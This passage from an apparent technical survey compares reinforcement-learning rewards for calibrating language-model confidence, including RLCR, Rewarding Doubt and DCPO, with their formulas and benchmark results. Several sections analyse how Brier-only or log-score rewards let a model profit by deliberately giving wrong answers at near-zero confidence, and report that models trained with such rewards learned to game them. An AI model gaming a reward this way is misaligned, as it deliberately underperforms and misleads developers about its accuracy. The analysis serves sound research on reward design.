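where $\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

In the last form, the second term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would give at most 0.09.

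The Brier penalty alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. An honest model would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average, or −0.24 at 60% confidence, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With the reward for correctness added, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, and an honest attempt earns at least that much on average.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 3% and an AUROC of 0.69. Most of the improvement in calibration over RLVR came from the reward rather than the written analysis. RLCR without the analysis still had an ECE of 9%, while prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its ECE from 37% to 34%.

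A separate model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 7%, but it requires running a second large model. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 24%, compared with 21% for RLCR, neither of which is low. RLCR also still gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question, so the confidence it learned on one task only partly carried over to others.

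### Log scores and rewards that a model can game

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a different proper scoring rule from the Brier score, rewarding a model with $\log q$ when it is right and $\log(1-q)$ when it is wrong. The expected reward, $p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$, is again highest at $q=p$. This rule penalizes a wrong answer given with certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The researchers keep $q$ slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the reward stays finite.

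A log score can't simply replace the Brier term in RLCR. With a reward of 1 for correctness, an honest model would earn

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is −0.07 at $p=0.6$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0. Giving such an answer pays better whenever the model has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness shrinks the problem without quite removing it. With a reward of 10, only answers with less than about a 0.01% chance would tempt the model to cheat.

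*Rewarding Doubt* avoids this by having the model generate an answer, adding that answer to the prompt, and training only the confidence the model assigns to it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 34.6% to 2.3% and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Leng and colleagues' two fixes, which don't need correct answers, had ECEs of 33% and 36% in the same comparison, so training with known correct answers seems to improve calibration a lot.

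The improvement varied among other models. Their ECE on TriviaQA was between 28% and 53% before training, and afterwards it was 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 9.2% for Gemma-2-9B and 14.8% for Qwen-2.5-3B. The improvement also carried over to some tasks better than others. The TriviaQA-trained model's ECE fell from 45% to 11% on medical exam questions but went from 28% to 29% on CommonsenseQA. AUROC rose on both tasks.

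In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe when the model learns to answer and to rate its answers at the same time. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The conditions are

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+),$$

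where $0^+$ means a confidence just above zero. The equation makes honesty the best policy. The inequality on its right makes the reward for right answers rise with confidence, or at least not fall, and the reward for wrong answers do the opposite.

The last condition prevents cheating. An honest model's expected reward is $W(p)=p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. Because its stated confidence is already the best one, a small change in $q$ makes no difference, and the slope of $W$ is simply $f(p)-g(p)$. A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward, provided that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, it is enough to check this near zero:

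| Reward | If right | If wrong | Difference near $q=0$ | Can a model gain by answering wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | $1$ | $0$ | 1 | No |
| Brier score alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | −1 | Yes |
| RLCR | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 0 | No |
| Correctness plus log score | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | −∞ | Yes |
| Brier–log hybrid | $q$ | $q+\ln(1-q)$ | 0 | No |

RLVR passes this test, but it gives the same reward at every stated confidence, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence honestly. RLCR also passes, but if the Brier penalty were weighted any more heavily than the reward for correctness, cheating would earn more reward on some questions. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to game them on some questions in practical datasets, and that the safe rewards were resistant to this.

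These rewards can be read as quiz scores. If a right answer earns 1 point, a pass earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A model that states a confidence $q$ in effect answers in every quiz with a threshold below $q$ and passes on the rest. RLCR's reward equals the total score over all thresholds when the quiz at threshold $t$ has a weight of $2(1-t)$. Other weights give other safe rewards, so a developer can choose which mistakes matter most.

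When an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, RLCR penalizes stating 80% and stating 40% equally, by 0.04. The Brier–log hybrid gives a penalty of 0.077 for 80% and 0.038 for 40%. A perfect learner would state 60% under either reward, but real models make errors, and Tan and colleagues found that rewards like the hybrid tended to push models towards underconfidence compared with the other rewards. This tendency could suit a medical assistant better than a trivia game.

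### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues claim that rewarding correct answers fundamentally conflicts with rewarding calibrated confidence. In their account, correct answers tend to be more confident, so training that makes them more frequent also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, so the gradients for the two goals point in opposing directions.

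The proof leaves out one effect, which is that accuracy rises too. Take one question, and let $d$ be the average confidence of the model's right responses minus that of its wrong ones. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by $\varepsilon$ and mean confidence by $d\varepsilon$. The overconfidence gap therefore changes by

$$-(1-d)\,\varepsilon.$$

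Since $d$ can't exceed 1, the gap never widens. If right responses average 95% confidence and wrong ones 85%, shifting 10% of the probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by ten points and confidence by one, which makes the model less overconfident. The conflict in the proof appears only if the calibration target stays fixed while the accuracy it should match improves. RLCR's reward gives a second reason for doubt, because a single policy, the most accurate honest one, maximises it.

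A method can have the right optimum and still learn badly, so the experiments matter more here than the proofs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* claims "no loss in accuracy" in its conference abstract and, more cautiously, that strong accuracy is maintained in a later version. The accuracy differences in its own tests were small and went in both directions. RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA and 0.2 points less accurate on maths. On unfamiliar datasets, it was 2.3 points more accurate after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points less accurate after training on maths.

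Ma and colleagues ran RLCR themselves and found a larger loss of accuracy. Averaged over their five maths sets, it scored 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. Part of that gap comes from asking the model to state its confidence, because GRPO scored only 57.4% when its prompt did so. But GRPO was not trained with that prompt and RLCR was, so 57.4% is probably too low a baseline. The losses were also largest on hard problems. RLCR matched GRPO on a general set of maths problems but scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with GRPO's 42.5%, a difference of about three problems out of 30. It was also five points less accurate on one of three programming tests and, with a Llama model, 7.5 points less accurate on the general maths set.

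Performance on hard problems might suffer under RLCR partly because of its reward formula. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. A model that has learned to state 10% confidence on hard problems therefore gains only 0.2 from getting one right, compared with 1 under RLVR, so it has less incentive to improve on them. Whether this happened in practice depends on how the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of responses. Damani and colleagues removed part of GRPO's usual rescaling, so differences in details like this could help explain why the two research teams got different results.

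If this is the cause, separating the two rewards should help. Ma and colleagues do so in DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation). The tokens of the reasoning and answer learn only from correctness, and the tokens of the stated confidence learn only from a second reward:

$$R_c=-\Bigl|\,q-\tfrac12\bigl(\bar R+\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\bigr)\Bigr|,$$

where $\bar R$ is the share of the eight sampled responses to the question that were right. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as GRPO, with an ECE of 12.8%, slightly below RLCR's 13.9%. When the researchers kept everything else but merged the updates, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 25.8%. This is better evidence for decoupling than the proof is, although the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

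The paper's guarantee of calibration assumes a proper scoring rule, but its confidence reward uses an absolute difference, which is not one. If six in ten responses to a question are right and the model can't tell which, the reward is highest when the model states 80% confidence. For a question with a 30% success rate, the reward is highest at 15%. With a squared difference, the reward would be highest at 60% and 30%, and the decoupling would remain intact.

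### Published figures for the models of 2026

The models in these training experiments have at most 14 billion parameters. Developers' reports offer little to compare them with, since the nine that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration figures. For GPT-5.2, the ownership test gives only a drop in ECE, which doesn't show how well calibrated the model is in ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the training tasks but left models almost certain of every answer. A published ECE would therefore need to be reported with accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC. It would be more informative if it also covered tasks unlike those in training.
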